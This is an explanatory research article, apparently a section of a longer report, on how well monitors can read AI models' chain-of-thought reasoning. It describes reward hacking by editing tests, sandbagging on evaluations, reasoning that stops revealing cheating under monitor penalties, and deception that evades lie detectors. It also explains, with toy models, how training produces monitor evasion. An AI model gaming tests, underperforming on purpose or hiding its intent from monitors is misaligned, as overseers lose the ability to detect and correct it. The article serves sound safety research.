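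Larger models scored somewhat higher on controllability, though the effect tapered off. Scores fell when models reasoned for longer and as they went through reinforcement learning. The controllability of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model, dropped by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by at most four percentage points. An automated search found prompts that brought out more control, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

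OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. Baker and colleagues had already described a coding agent that cheated with no sign of it in its reasoning, so low controllability didn't rule out every kind of evasion. OpenAI acknowledged that other mechanisms, including optimization pressure on the reasoning, could still reduce monitorability. It proposed using controllability as an early warning and began publishing the score with new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 0.3% on reasoning 10,000 characters long.

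The warning came about six months later. Financial Express gives scores for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but GPT-6 Astra reached 60.9%.

A model is much less likely to follow an instruction throughout a long text than a short one. If it breaks the instruction in one sentence out of 50, at random, it has a 36% chance of getting through 50 sentences without a slip, but only about a 0.004% chance of getting through 500. By the same calculation, Astra's success rate of 60.9% over roughly 1,000 tokens would fall to 0.609¹⁰, or about 0.7%, over 10,000. Real slips are probably not independent, since some instructions are harder than others and a model that has followed one for a page may well continue to do so. The calculation is still consistent with AISI's tests, which asked models to leave specified content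 out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

This offers less protection than it may seem to, because a model hiding a plan needs to control only the sentences that would reveal it, not every sentence of a long transcript. If there are three such sentences and the model slips in one sentence out of 50, it has a 94% chance of keeping the plan hidden. Recognising which sentences are incriminating may be harder, particularly when the monitor can combine small clues from different places.

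### Why reinforcement learning can push control either way

In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase CoT controllability. This result and the apparently opposite March result for OLMo can both be true, because they concern different models and, probably more importantly, different training.

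OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math learned from rewards for correct answers to maths problems. The reward did not depend on following instructions about how to reason, so updates that improved the model's maths could erode whatever ability it initially had to follow them. This sort of training also tends to make reasoning longer, which by itself lowers the score.

The November study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Developers train such models on a far wider range of tasks, including many that require following detailed instructions throughout a long task. A general tendency to follow instructions could spread from a model's answers and actions to its reasoning, even if nobody grades the reasoning. Training on an earlier model's reasoning could have a similar effect. If that reasoning is already orderly and follows instructions, the new model practices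 writing that way before reinforcement learning begins.

This explanation is plausible but not established. OpenAI said in March that it did not know why controllability was so low, and without knowing that, it is hard to be confident about why it rose. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model with the same reinforcement learning, add tasks that reward following instructions for only one of them, and compare their scores at equal reasoning lengths. If controllability rose only in that copy, the content of the tasks would be the likely cause. The March study did not include training to raise controllability, so its low scores don't show how controllable training could make a model.

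### Doing without written reasoning

A model's control over its chain of thought matters less if it can reason without writing. Korbak and colleagues' case for reading the chain of thought depends on how much a model can compute before it writes the next token, and that amount has grown. AISI gave models maths problems and did not let them write down any working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before solved problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

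OpenAI's November study treats this ability, along with controllability, as an indirect measure of how hard a model will be to monitor. It found that the ability improves as base models (models that have had only their initial training on text) reach lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For N tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. Lower perplexity is one of the main things developers aim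 for in a base model, so they would have to give up some general progress to avoid this side effect.

draganover mentions that The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs its computation through the same layers several times before it writes a token. This would weaken the argument from a fixed stack of layers, because each extra pass lets the model take more dependent steps without writing them down. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report confused but did not explain how.

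Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes less. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, so a company processing millions of requests has a commercial reason to prefer the stronger one.

Being able to solve a competition problem silently doesn't mean a model can also plan to fool a monitor. But the silent part of an evasion could be small. A model could work through a difficult software repair in writing and leave out only the decision to tamper with a test, a decision that probably takes far fewer steps than a 40-minute maths problem.

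### From instructed control to unprompted intent

When a tester tells a model to leave a word out of its reasoning, the tester supplies nearly everything that deliberate evasion requires: a reason to change a signal, which signal to change, and what the change should be. The remaining requirement is control, and a high score shows that the model has it. OpenAI made much the same point in March, saying that an ideal test would use models that pursue misaligned goals of their own accord and see whether they can control their reasoning to avoid a monitor.

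CoT-Control scores may also be poor estimates of how well a model can hide its reasoning. Omitting one revealing sentence might be much easier than writing a thousand tokens in lowercase, which conceals nothing. But some successes on the test wouldn't help a model hide, because a model that answers a genetics question without the word "chromosome" may still leave its reasoning clear to a reader.

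A low controllability score is reassuring only if the model was trying. GPT-5.2's trouble with "XOR" looks like a genuine failure, since the model noted its mistake and kept making it. But OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. As models get better at recognising tests, low scores will be weaker evidence than they were in March. High scores don't have this problem, because a model needs the ability to get them.

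Evidence is mixed on whether models with more control over their reasoning are better at evading monitoring. In separate tests for the November study, according to Inc. Russia, they were not. Yet Astra's monitorability fell further when researchers explicitly told it to evade a monitor, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Controllability may be one of several influences on evasion, and too weak to predict how a handful of models will rank.

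The results closest to unprompted evasion come from tests in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. In one evaluation, GPT-6 Astra shortened its chain of thought after researchers told it only that someone was monitoring it, according to OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with the model), as quoted by Infobae. Financial Express adds that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only commands to tools, with no written reasoning. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

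This is what we would expect from deliberate evasion, but there are more innocent explanations. The notice may work as a cue to be brief, or Astra may have found some attacks easy enough to carry out without writing anything first. Researchers could check whether the notice shortens reasoning just as much on tasks where there is nothing to hide. It would be more worrying if Astra kept the harmless parts of its reasoning and left out the incriminating ones. The system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, says that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. But that compares Astra with other models, not with itself when it believes that nobody is reading.

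A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Exame describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have made the violations sound justified, whether or not GPT-6 Astra wrote it with a reader in mind. AISI also points to the risk that models from the same family have similar blind spots, but that alone wouldn't explain why the reviewer missed more violations when it could read the reasoning.

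OpenAI does not think that Astra routinely deceives users, and some evidence supports this. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, a model whose reasoning reveals less would receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. Comparing the two models on violations that can be confirmed from their actions alone would show how much of the improvement is real.

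## How training against a monitor produces evasion, and when it does not

A small calculation shows how selected evasion can arise in a model that has no representation of the monitor, and why the training can seem to work for some time before the evasion appears.

### A toy model of selection

Suppose a coding agent handles each task in one of three ways: it works honestly, cheats openly by writing its plan in its reasoning, or cheats silently, with no plan in its reasoning. Each pattern has some probability of occurring, and none includes any thought about a monitor.

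Training reinforces an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average. If behaviour i makes up a share pᵢ of attempts and earns Rᵢ on average, and R̄ is the average over all attempts, a simple continuous version of the update is

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ · (Rᵢ − R̄)

Biologists use the same equation for variants that compete in a population. Its solution is

pᵢ(t) ∝ pᵢ(0) · exp(Rᵢ · t)

so each share grows in proportion to exp(reward × time), and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 1. Time here means the amount of training, in arbitrary units.

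At the start of training, the model works honestly in 60% of attempts, cheats openly in 39.9% and cheats silently in only 0.1%. Passing the tests gives a reward of 1, and a flag from the monitor subtracts 1. Honest work passes 30% of the time and is never flagged, so its average reward is 0.3. Cheating always passes, but the monitor flags 95% of open cheating and 5% of silent cheating, so the average reward is 0.05 for open cheating and 0.95 for silent cheating.

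| Time | Honest work | Open cheating | Silent cheating | Runs flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 38% | 95% |
| 5 | 81% | 15% | 3.5% | 15% | 78% |
| 10 | 46% | 2.5% | 51% | 5% | 9% |
| 15 | 3% | 0.05% | 97% | 5% | 5% |

At time 5, a developer would see real improvements, with fewer flags and more honest work, but silent cheating would be about 35 times as common as at the start. Honest work peaks at time 5.6 and then declines. Between times 10 and 15, cheating rises from 54% of runs to 97%, but the share of flagged runs hardly changes, so a developer who watched only the flags would miss the increase.

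Silent cheating overtakes honest work when

0.6 · exp(0.3t) = 0.001 · exp(0.95t)

Dividing gives exp(0.65t) = 600, so t = ln(600)/0.65, or about 9.8. The crossover time depends only logarithmically on the starting share of silent cheating. A share ten times smaller delays the crossover by 3.5 units, and a share of one in a million puts it at about 20.5.

In real training, a model has to produce a behaviour before training can reinforce it, so rarity matters more. Each run in the coding experiments of Wong and colleagues had 400 steps of 256 outputs, or 102,400 outputs. A behaviour with a constant probability of one in a million per output would have had about a 90% chance of never appearing in a run.

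A larger penalty may not help either. Let h be the average reward for honest work before any penalties, P the penalty, s the share of silent cheating that the monitor flags, and f its false-alarm rate on honest work. Silent cheating then outgrows honest work whenever

1 − h − P · (s − f) > 0

With no false alarms, the penalty would have to exceed 14 to reverse this. If the monitor also flags 5% of honest work, no penalty is large enough, because it falls equally on silent cheating and honest work. The penalty can shift training toward honest work only if the monitor distinguishes the two better than chance.

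### OpenAI's coding agent

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstration of this effect in a model's reasoning. In the two parts of their work, they used different agents and gave the monitor different information.

One part took place during the training of OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. The monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model that was simply told to look for cheating and had no special training. Reading the reasoning as well as the actions raised the share of cheating it caught from 60% to 95%. Most of that gain came from one of the two tricks counted, ending the test run early, which the monitor caught 93% of the time with the reasoning and 40% without it. For the other trick, skipping tests, it caught 97% with the reasoning and 80% without. GPT-4o-mini, a still weaker monitor, caught only 12% of cheating with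 the reasoning.

The two published examples of the monitor's misses suggest that the misses weren't random. In both, the monitor identified the trick but classified it as acceptable, in one case because the agent had also written some of the required code, and in the other because the monitor treated the skipped tests as covering optional features.

The monitor's verdict was not part of the reward in that run. To find out what would happen if it were, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced agent on the same kind of task. This agent had to repair a small codebase until all its unit tests passed. Its instructions told it not to change the tests or the software that ran them, but nothing stopped it from doing so. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one once they had undone the agent's changes to the tests. This definition misses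 other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the code, so it gives a lower bound on the amount of cheating. They found by inspection that changing the tests was the trick the agent learned most easily.

Without a penalty, the agent learned to cheat more and more, and it described the cheating in its reasoning. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning detected almost all of the cheating. The monitor had not changed, and its recall rose because the agent had become more explicit about it.

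The researchers then trained an agent that earned reward only for passing the tests, and a flag from the monitor cancelled that reward, as in the toy model. This agent solved more tasks honestly than the other agent throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking. Obfuscation means that misbehaviour continues but the monitored signal no longer shows it.

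They also compared this with using the monitor as a filter after training. Each agent attempted a task until the monitor accepted an attempt, up to 32 times. Early in training, the agent trained with the penalty produced more honest solutions under this filter than the agent trained without it, and the two cheated equally often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among the accepted solutions began to rise quickly for the agent trained with the penalty and stayed low for the other. Midway through training, the agent trained without the penalty often had all 32 attempts rejected, which is a poor result for anyone who needs working code but lets the developer see that something is wrong.

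At OpenAI, much as in the toy model, a real improvement came first, followed by cheating that the monitor missed. The main difference is that silent cheating nearly eliminates honest work in the toy model but did not at OpenAI. The toy model fixes the reward for honest work at 0.3 for every task. A real agent gets better at honest work as it trains, and some tasks are easy enough that it has little to gain from cheating.

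### Was the agent hiding its intent?

Baker and colleagues write that the agent learned to hide its intent in its chain of thought. They observed ordinary-looking reasoning followed by a tampered test. This pattern became common only in the agent trained with the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it, but it doesn't show that the agent aimed to avoid detection.

The toy model produces a similar pattern without any such aim, so the rise and fall of the measurements can't settle the question. The cheating was also simple. The monitor saw only the agent's reasoning, so the agent could edit a test openly without being penalized for the edit itself. Baker and colleagues say hacks this simple were possible only because of that limit. The agent therefore didn't need to plan to evade this monitor, since its reasoning only had to lack certain sentences.

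There is better evidence that the cheating leaves traces inside such a model. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces the effect on open models in two settings, one with an honest way to earn the reward and one without. Activation probes still detected most of the cheating after the written reasoning stopped revealing it. These models therefore had some internal information about what they were doing, but they could represent the cheating without representing the monitor.

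Baker and colleagues looked for signs that a model knew it was in training or under evaluation. A separate monitor flagged a few hundred samples, most of them false positives. The search provides little evidence about the agent trained with the penalty, because it covered the run of the more advanced model, whose reward included no monitor, and it could detect awareness only if the model wrote it down.

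Even the word "obfuscating" may be too strong. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues reserve it for reasoning that actively encourages the monitor to believe something false, so that the monitor does worse than chance. A monitor that flags 2% of cheating runs and 2% of honest ones performs at chance, even though its recall is only 2%. To do worse, it would have to flag honest runs more often than cheating ones. Low recall alone could therefore mean only that the reasoning has become uninformative.

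"The agent's reasoning stopped revealing its cheating" would describe the result without implying a cause. The stronger wording could still be true, since training against a monitor might favour planning that the monitor can't see. To test this, researchers would need to vary both the reward and the agent's evidence about who is reading its reasoning.

### When penalties work

A monitor's average accuracy matters less than whether its mistakes form a pattern the model can exploit. Wong and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping some correct labels to create artificial monitors with known accuracy and no such pattern. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed reward hacking and preserved the model's ability to solve problems as well as, or better than, real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Most runs with the real monitors still ended in reward hacking.

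The model in these experiments, Qwen3-4B, answered without a chain of thought, so any evasion it learned was in its outputs and activations. The changes in its outputs look like the result of selection. One feature, slightly more common in hacks that the judge missed, appeared in 5% of hacks without monitoring and in 29% with it. Its correlation with the judge's accuracy on hacks was only about −0.03, so the feature by itself explains little of the failure.

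Four judges had similar accuracy before training, so testing them at that stage gave little warning of how well each would hold up once the model trained against it. The more capable judges generally held up better. After training, the model solved 19.4% of test problems correctly with the strongest judge and 12.7% with the weakest. What the model learned also worked against judges it had not trained with. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. Replacing the monitor after training may therefore not restore much of the lost accuracy, although Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better instructions might have done better.

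Choosing the size of the penalty is also difficult. A penalty of only half the reward for a correct answer did not reduce reward hacking at all, and the model could keep hacking without evading the monitor. Similarly, in the toy model with a penalty of 0.5, open cheating earns 0.525, more than honest work, and makes up 72% of attempts at time 10. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more effectively in Wong and colleagues' experiments. But when they doubled the weight and made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only incorrect answers.

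A different approach is to make honest work more rewarding. Wong and colleagues compared a hard set of problems, of which the untrained model solved 20%, with an easy set, of which it solved 49%. Without a monitor, every run on the hard set ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set. Hacking on the easy set also appeared about 70 steps later on average.

Raising the reward for honest work from 0.3 to 0.7 in the toy model delays the crossover from 9.8 to about 25.6, but doesn't prevent it. To check whether easier problems also only delay evasion, Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the easy runs. They saw only minor changes, which suggests that the benefit can last. This is probably because the model gets better at honest solutions while there is little incentive to cheat, whereas the toy model never improves at anything.

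How far training can move the model also matters. Developers often subtract a second penalty for departing from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. If β is the weight of this penalty, the best achievable mix of behaviours in the toy model is

pᵢ ∝ pᵢ(0) · exp(Rᵢ / β)

This is the earlier solution with 1/β in place of time. A weight β of 0.2 holds the agent at the mix it reached at time 5, with 81% honest work, however long training continues. A weight of 0.067 lets it reach the mix at time 15, with 97% silent cheating. Honest work and silent cheating are equally common at a weight of about 0.10, so a fairly small change in the weight can turn a good outcome into a very bad one. In a real run, nobody would know beforehand where that point is.

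The lie-detector experiments at FAR.AI give this some support. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) identifies three factors that determine whether a model becomes honest: the detector's recall, the strength of the KL penalty, and how much the model explores during training. The model received 2 points for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie that it caught. Exploration depended on the training method. When the model learned from its own newly generated answers, deception rates could exceed 85%, but the model became honest if recall or the KL penalty was high enough. When it learned from a fixed collection of answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall. A model that doesn't generate new answers during training has less opportunity to come across lies that the detector misses.

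Under this scoring, a detector that misses lies at random must catch more than a third of them for honesty to score higher than lying. If it catches a share r of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − r) − r, or 2 − 3r, points on average, compared with 1 point for honesty. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 35% of lies even at its strictest threshold, so if its misses had been random, honesty should have earned at least slightly more at every threshold. Some models still became overwhelmingly deceptive, which suggests that the misses followed a pattern. Cundy and Gleave did find that the detector relied partly on the syntax of the answers.

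### Rewards for the output and rewards for the reasoning

Experiments on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor have given inconsistent results. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict the outcome before training. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the final output, such as whether code passes its tests, and a part that depends only on the text of the chain of thought, such as a monitor's penalty.

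These parts act on different things. The reward for the reasoning text favours certain words, whatever computation lies behind them. The reward for the output favours whatever computation produces a good output, however the model describes it. The researchers assume that a model's reasoning text reflects the important computation at first, and ask whether the two parts of the reward allow it to stay that way. They distinguish three cases:

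- **Aligned:** text that scores well leads the model towards computation that also improves the output. An example is a reward for logically sound steps in a derivation, since writing sound steps helps the model reach the right answer.
- **Orthogonal:** some text can score well and also describe the computation accurately. If the reward favours reasoning in capital letters, a model that plans to cheat can announce the plan in capitals, and a monitor can still read it.
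- **In conflict:** text that scores well can't describe the computation that the output reward requires. If passing the tests takes cheating, and the monitor penalizes any mention of cheating, no honest description of the computation earns full reward.

The researchers tested this in two environments. In one, a model inserted a backdoor, a hidden weakness, into code, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, a model had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The researchers classified several rewards for the reasoning text as in conflict, orthogonal or aligned, then trained models on them. Monitorability collapsed with the rewards classified as in conflict and stayed high with the others.

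In the coin task, one of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty. To keep its reasoning short, the model used abbreviations that made it unclear what it was tracking. The penalty did not depend on a monitor's verdict, so "conflict" covers more than selected evasion. It describes any case in which the text with the highest reward is not the most explanatory, whether or not anyone intended to penalize explanations.

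Rewards in conflict were also considerably harder to optimize. The researchers attribute this to a strong tendency in language models to write reasoning that matches what they are doing, which training has to overcome. This would help explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation even though the rewards favoured it. In the toy model, such a tendency corresponds to a very small starting share for silent cheating. Training that stops at time 5 produces mostly honest work, but the same training continued to time 15 does not, so a failure to find obfuscation offers limited reassurance. It is most informative when researchers also report how long they trained and whether the reward was still rising.

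Classifying a reward can be harder than these examples suggest, because it depends on what the model can do. For example, a penalty for reasoning about cheating conflicts with the task reward when the agent can solve the task only by cheating. There is no conflict when the agent can solve the task honestly, because it can write an honest plan, carry it out and earn full reward. A training run usually contains both kinds of task, and a task can move from one kind to the other as the agent improves. This fits Wong and colleagues' result that easier problems reduce hacking.

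However, a model won't necessarily use an honest solution just because one is available. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports obfuscation both in the setting with an honest route to reward and in the setting without one. The outcome may depend on which route is easier to learn, which developers can't determine from the reward before training.

Monitoring can fail even when training places no reward on the reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models with flawed rewards on the output alone, and their monitor flagged only 18% of the resulting hacks on average.

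### Does necessary reasoning stay visible?

A natural reply is that tampering with a test takes little thought, but serious misbehaviour, such as a long attack on a company's network, would take a great deal, and a model that needs to think in text can't leave that thinking out.

Scott Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emmons and colleagues divided tasks by whether a model needs its chain of thought to complete them. If it doesn't, the text may rationalize an answer that the model has already computed. Earlier demonstrations of misleading reasoning used tasks of that kind, such as multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer. Where the model needed the reasoning, Emmons and colleagues measured perfect or nearly perfect monitorability.

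The same argument applies in the toy model. Suppose silent cheating succeeds only a fraction q of the time, because the agent does worse without written reasoning. Its average reward is then q − 0.05, so training favors it over honest work only if q is above 0.35. The value of q is close to 1 for a trick as easy as editing a test, but it may be close to 0 for an attack that takes hours of planning. In that case, training has almost no successful silent cheating to reinforce, even if the monitor would miss it.

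*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that whenever a misaligned action needs reasoning, monitoring requires the incriminating part of that reasoning to appear in a form the monitor can read. But a model that needs its chain of thought for a task might not need it for the incriminating part.

In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues tested this distinction with medical diagnosis. A model received a patient's details, including test results, age and sex, and had to choose one of ten thyroid conditions. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary when the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. In those cases the reasoning can't be a rationalization of an answer the model already had.

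To find out whether a detail influenced the diagnosis, they removed the sentence containing it from the prompt and generated many new answers. Let p₁ be the share of correct diagnoses with the detail and p₀ the share without it. The detail must then have influenced at least a fraction

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct diagnoses. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, the detail mattered in at least 20% of its correct answers. A language model then judged how often the reasoning actually used the detail. Merely repeating it in a summary of the case did not count. If the reasoning used the detail in only 2% of correct answers, it would reveal at most a tenth of the influence.

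With Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and an item labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never acknowledged either.

The patient's sex and the other item must have influenced the answer mostly through the written reasoning, even though the text did not mention them, rather than through a silent adjustment at the end. Bürger and colleagues checked this by taking reasoning the model had written without one of these details in the prompt, and finding the point after which its answer no longer changed. They then added the detail to the prompt, kept the reasoning up to that point fixed, and made the model answer immediately. The patient's sex now had only about 7% of its full effect, and the other item about 14%.

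Bürger and colleagues conclude that calling reasoning "necessary" is too coarse, and propose a scale. At the lowest level, the model doesn't need its reasoning at all. At the next, it needs the reasoning for the answer, but not for the property that the monitor is looking for. Above that, it can't process the property separately from the reasoning, but the property might merely bias steps that are mainly about something else. At the highest level, the model has to spend many consecutive steps on the property itself. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues very probably tested the highest level, which would explain why the two sets of results differ.

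*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) mentions a compatible result from MonitorBench, a set of tests for chain-of-thought monitoring. Chains of thought were harder to monitor when an inserted cue mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the intermediate reasoning.

Reward hacking could occur anywhere on this scale. An agent may need pages of reasoning to discover that it can't fix a fault, then decide to tamper with a test without writing anything more. The difficulty of the cheating is therefore a better guide to whether it will be visible than the difficulty of the task. A hack that needed a long plan of its own would be at the highest level, where Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work.

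The thyroid result is weaker evidence about deliberate schemes than about biases. A patient's sex can tip a diagnosis through many small nudges, and the model may not think about it at all. A plan to break into a server can't work that way. The result is probably more comparable to an agent that reviews another model's code a little too generously, where each judgement looks reasonable but the judgements are wrong taken together. Bürger and colleagues also studied only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Their method assumes that good reasoning would mention any detail that has a measurable effect.

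None of these models was trained against a monitor in the experiments. That makes the failures more troubling in one respect, because nobody had rewarded them, but it also means the results don't show how optimization pressure would affect reasoning that a model needs. Bürger and colleagues explicitly exclude such direct pressure from their prediction about the highest level.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to succeed, and necessity is part of only one of them. Google DeepMind's coin task suggests how monitoring could fail even when a model needs its written reasoning. The model had to keep track of the flips, and under the length penalty it kept doing so in writing, but in abbreviations that an outside reader could not interpret with confidence. A model that needs its written reasoning must write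 something it can use, but training can change how much of it a monitor understands.

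## Monitors that fail although training never targeted them

If penalizing suspicious reasoning teaches a model to leave it out, developers can penalize only suspicious answers and actions, without using the chain-of-thought monitor in training. OpenAI proposed this after its experiment with the coding agent. It removes the direct incentive to write harmless-looking reasoning, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) showed that the reasoning can still stop revealing misbehaviour.

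### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

A language model writes its chain of thought and its answer with the same weights, so an update that makes it less likely to mention tampering in its answer also changes the probabilities of what it writes in its chain of thought. According to Drori and colleagues, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalize and make its chain of thought look safe too.

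They also describe a mechanism that doesn't depend on such generalization. Since the basic training update reinforces everything in a high-scoring attempt, reasoning that tends to precede safe-looking outputs becomes more likely, even when the reward depends only on the output.

Suppose a coding agent cheats in every attempt at a task. It writes out its plan in 99% of attempts, and its reasoning is bland in the other 1%. A monitor sees only the agent's final report. Because the agent tends to repeat what it has just written, the monitor flags 80% of reports that follow an explicit plan and 20% of reports that follow bland reasoning. If passing the tests adds 1 point and a flag subtracts 1 point, attempts with an explicit plan score 0.2 on average and those with bland reasoning score 0.8. In the toy model of selection from the previous section, bland reasoning becomes more common than explicit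 planning after ln(99)/0.6, or about 7.7, units of training, although nobody has graded the reasoning.

The agent might instead learn to plan openly and leave the plan out of its report. If the monitor then flagged only 30% of the reports that follow an explicit plan, bland reasoning would earn 0.1 more reward than explicit planning, which would remove most of the training pressure on the reasoning. So the result depends partly on whether training changes the agent's reasoning or its reporting faster.

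In both cases, the reward favours reports that the output monitor misses, so training selects for evading that monitor. The monitor that reads the reasoning does not affect the reward, so its failure is an incidental loss of visibility.

Each mechanism has a possible remedy. A developer could use separate weights for the reasoning and the answer, so that habits can't pass from one to the other, or apply the penalty only to the answer's tokens, so that it no longer reinforces the reasoning that came before. A possible drawback of the second remedy is that the penalty could no longer teach the model to reason its way to better behaviour. Drori and colleagues introduced two mitigations for these problems and report that they improved the balance between monitorability and task performance compared with regular training.

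### Obfuscation on tasks outside training

If a model learned to omit incriminating reasoning only on the tasks it trained on, developers could still rely on monitoring on other tasks. In 2026, researchers tested whether the omission was limited to training tasks, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions whose prompts leaked information such as a grader's scores for the options or the user's opinion. The researchers told the models to ignore this information but rewarded the answer it pointed to.

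A language model penalized text that revealed this kind of cheating. In some runs the penalty applied to the chain of thought, and in others only to a summary that the model being trained wrote afterwards for the user. Each run trained the model on three of the four question sets and 800 ordinary questions. The researchers then tested it on the fourth set and on medical questions in which the user held a false and dangerous belief.

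When the penalty applied to the chain of thought, the models cheated almost as often as possible on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same happened on the fourth set and the medical questions, so selected evasion had spread to tasks outside the training set. When the penalty applied only to the summary, the models also cheated without visible signs in their reasoning, including on the unseen tasks.

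In one medical case, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning about basic first aid for burns, then chose the essential oils the user favoured over the correct treatment. In other cases, the reasoning had little to do with the question, or looked like ordinary work but still arrived at the answer the leak pointed to. The researchers describe the uncertainty as feigned, though training could have favoured confused reasoning without any intent to mislead.

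The models might have learned a narrow rule about the tags that marked the leaked information, so the researchers removed the tags and wrote the leaks into ordinary prose. The effect carried over, but it was weaker. With Qwen3-8B, it appeared when the unseen task was choosing code or using leaked scores, but not when the task was agreeing with a user's factual claim.

These experiments used one family of models and artificial tasks on which a model can cheat without any written reasoning. The published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs. The experiments are good evidence that obfuscation can spread this way, but they don't show how often it does.

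### A score for monitorability

Comparing such results requires a measure that doesn't depend on how often each model misbehaves. Accuracy is unsuitable because a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate when a model cheats in 1% of attempts.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study that OpenAI published in December 2025, adapted a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

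The score multiplies the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0. Flipping a coin for each case gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

A monitor can score below 0.25 and still be better than guessing. For example, one that flags 18% of the cheating and no honest work scores only 0.18, but all its flags are correct. Cautious monitors and useless ones can both score low, so it helps to see recall and false alarms separately.

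The score needs an adjustment when researchers cause the misbehaviour by changing something, such as adding a hint to a question. In an example by Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must therefore account for at least (85 − 25)/85, or about 71%, of the times the model picks that option with the hint present. Nobody can tell which individual choices the hint caused, so the monitor gets full credit for recall if it flags at least 71% of them. The adjusted score also combines the false-alarm rates with and without the hint, so that a monitor can't do well just by recognizing whether an attempt included the change.

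### Flawed rewards without a monitor

Yan and Hewitt used this score to study training in which no monitor affected the reward. They trained two copies of each model on the same prompts, one with a reward that matched the task and the other with a flawed reward that favoured something else.

| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the flawed reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit |
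| Judging | Fair scores for two responses that people liked equally, one by Google's Gemini and one by Anthropic's Claude | A score of about 0.9 out of 1 for the Gemini response |
| Coding | A solution that passes all ten tests | A solution that passes some tests and fails others |

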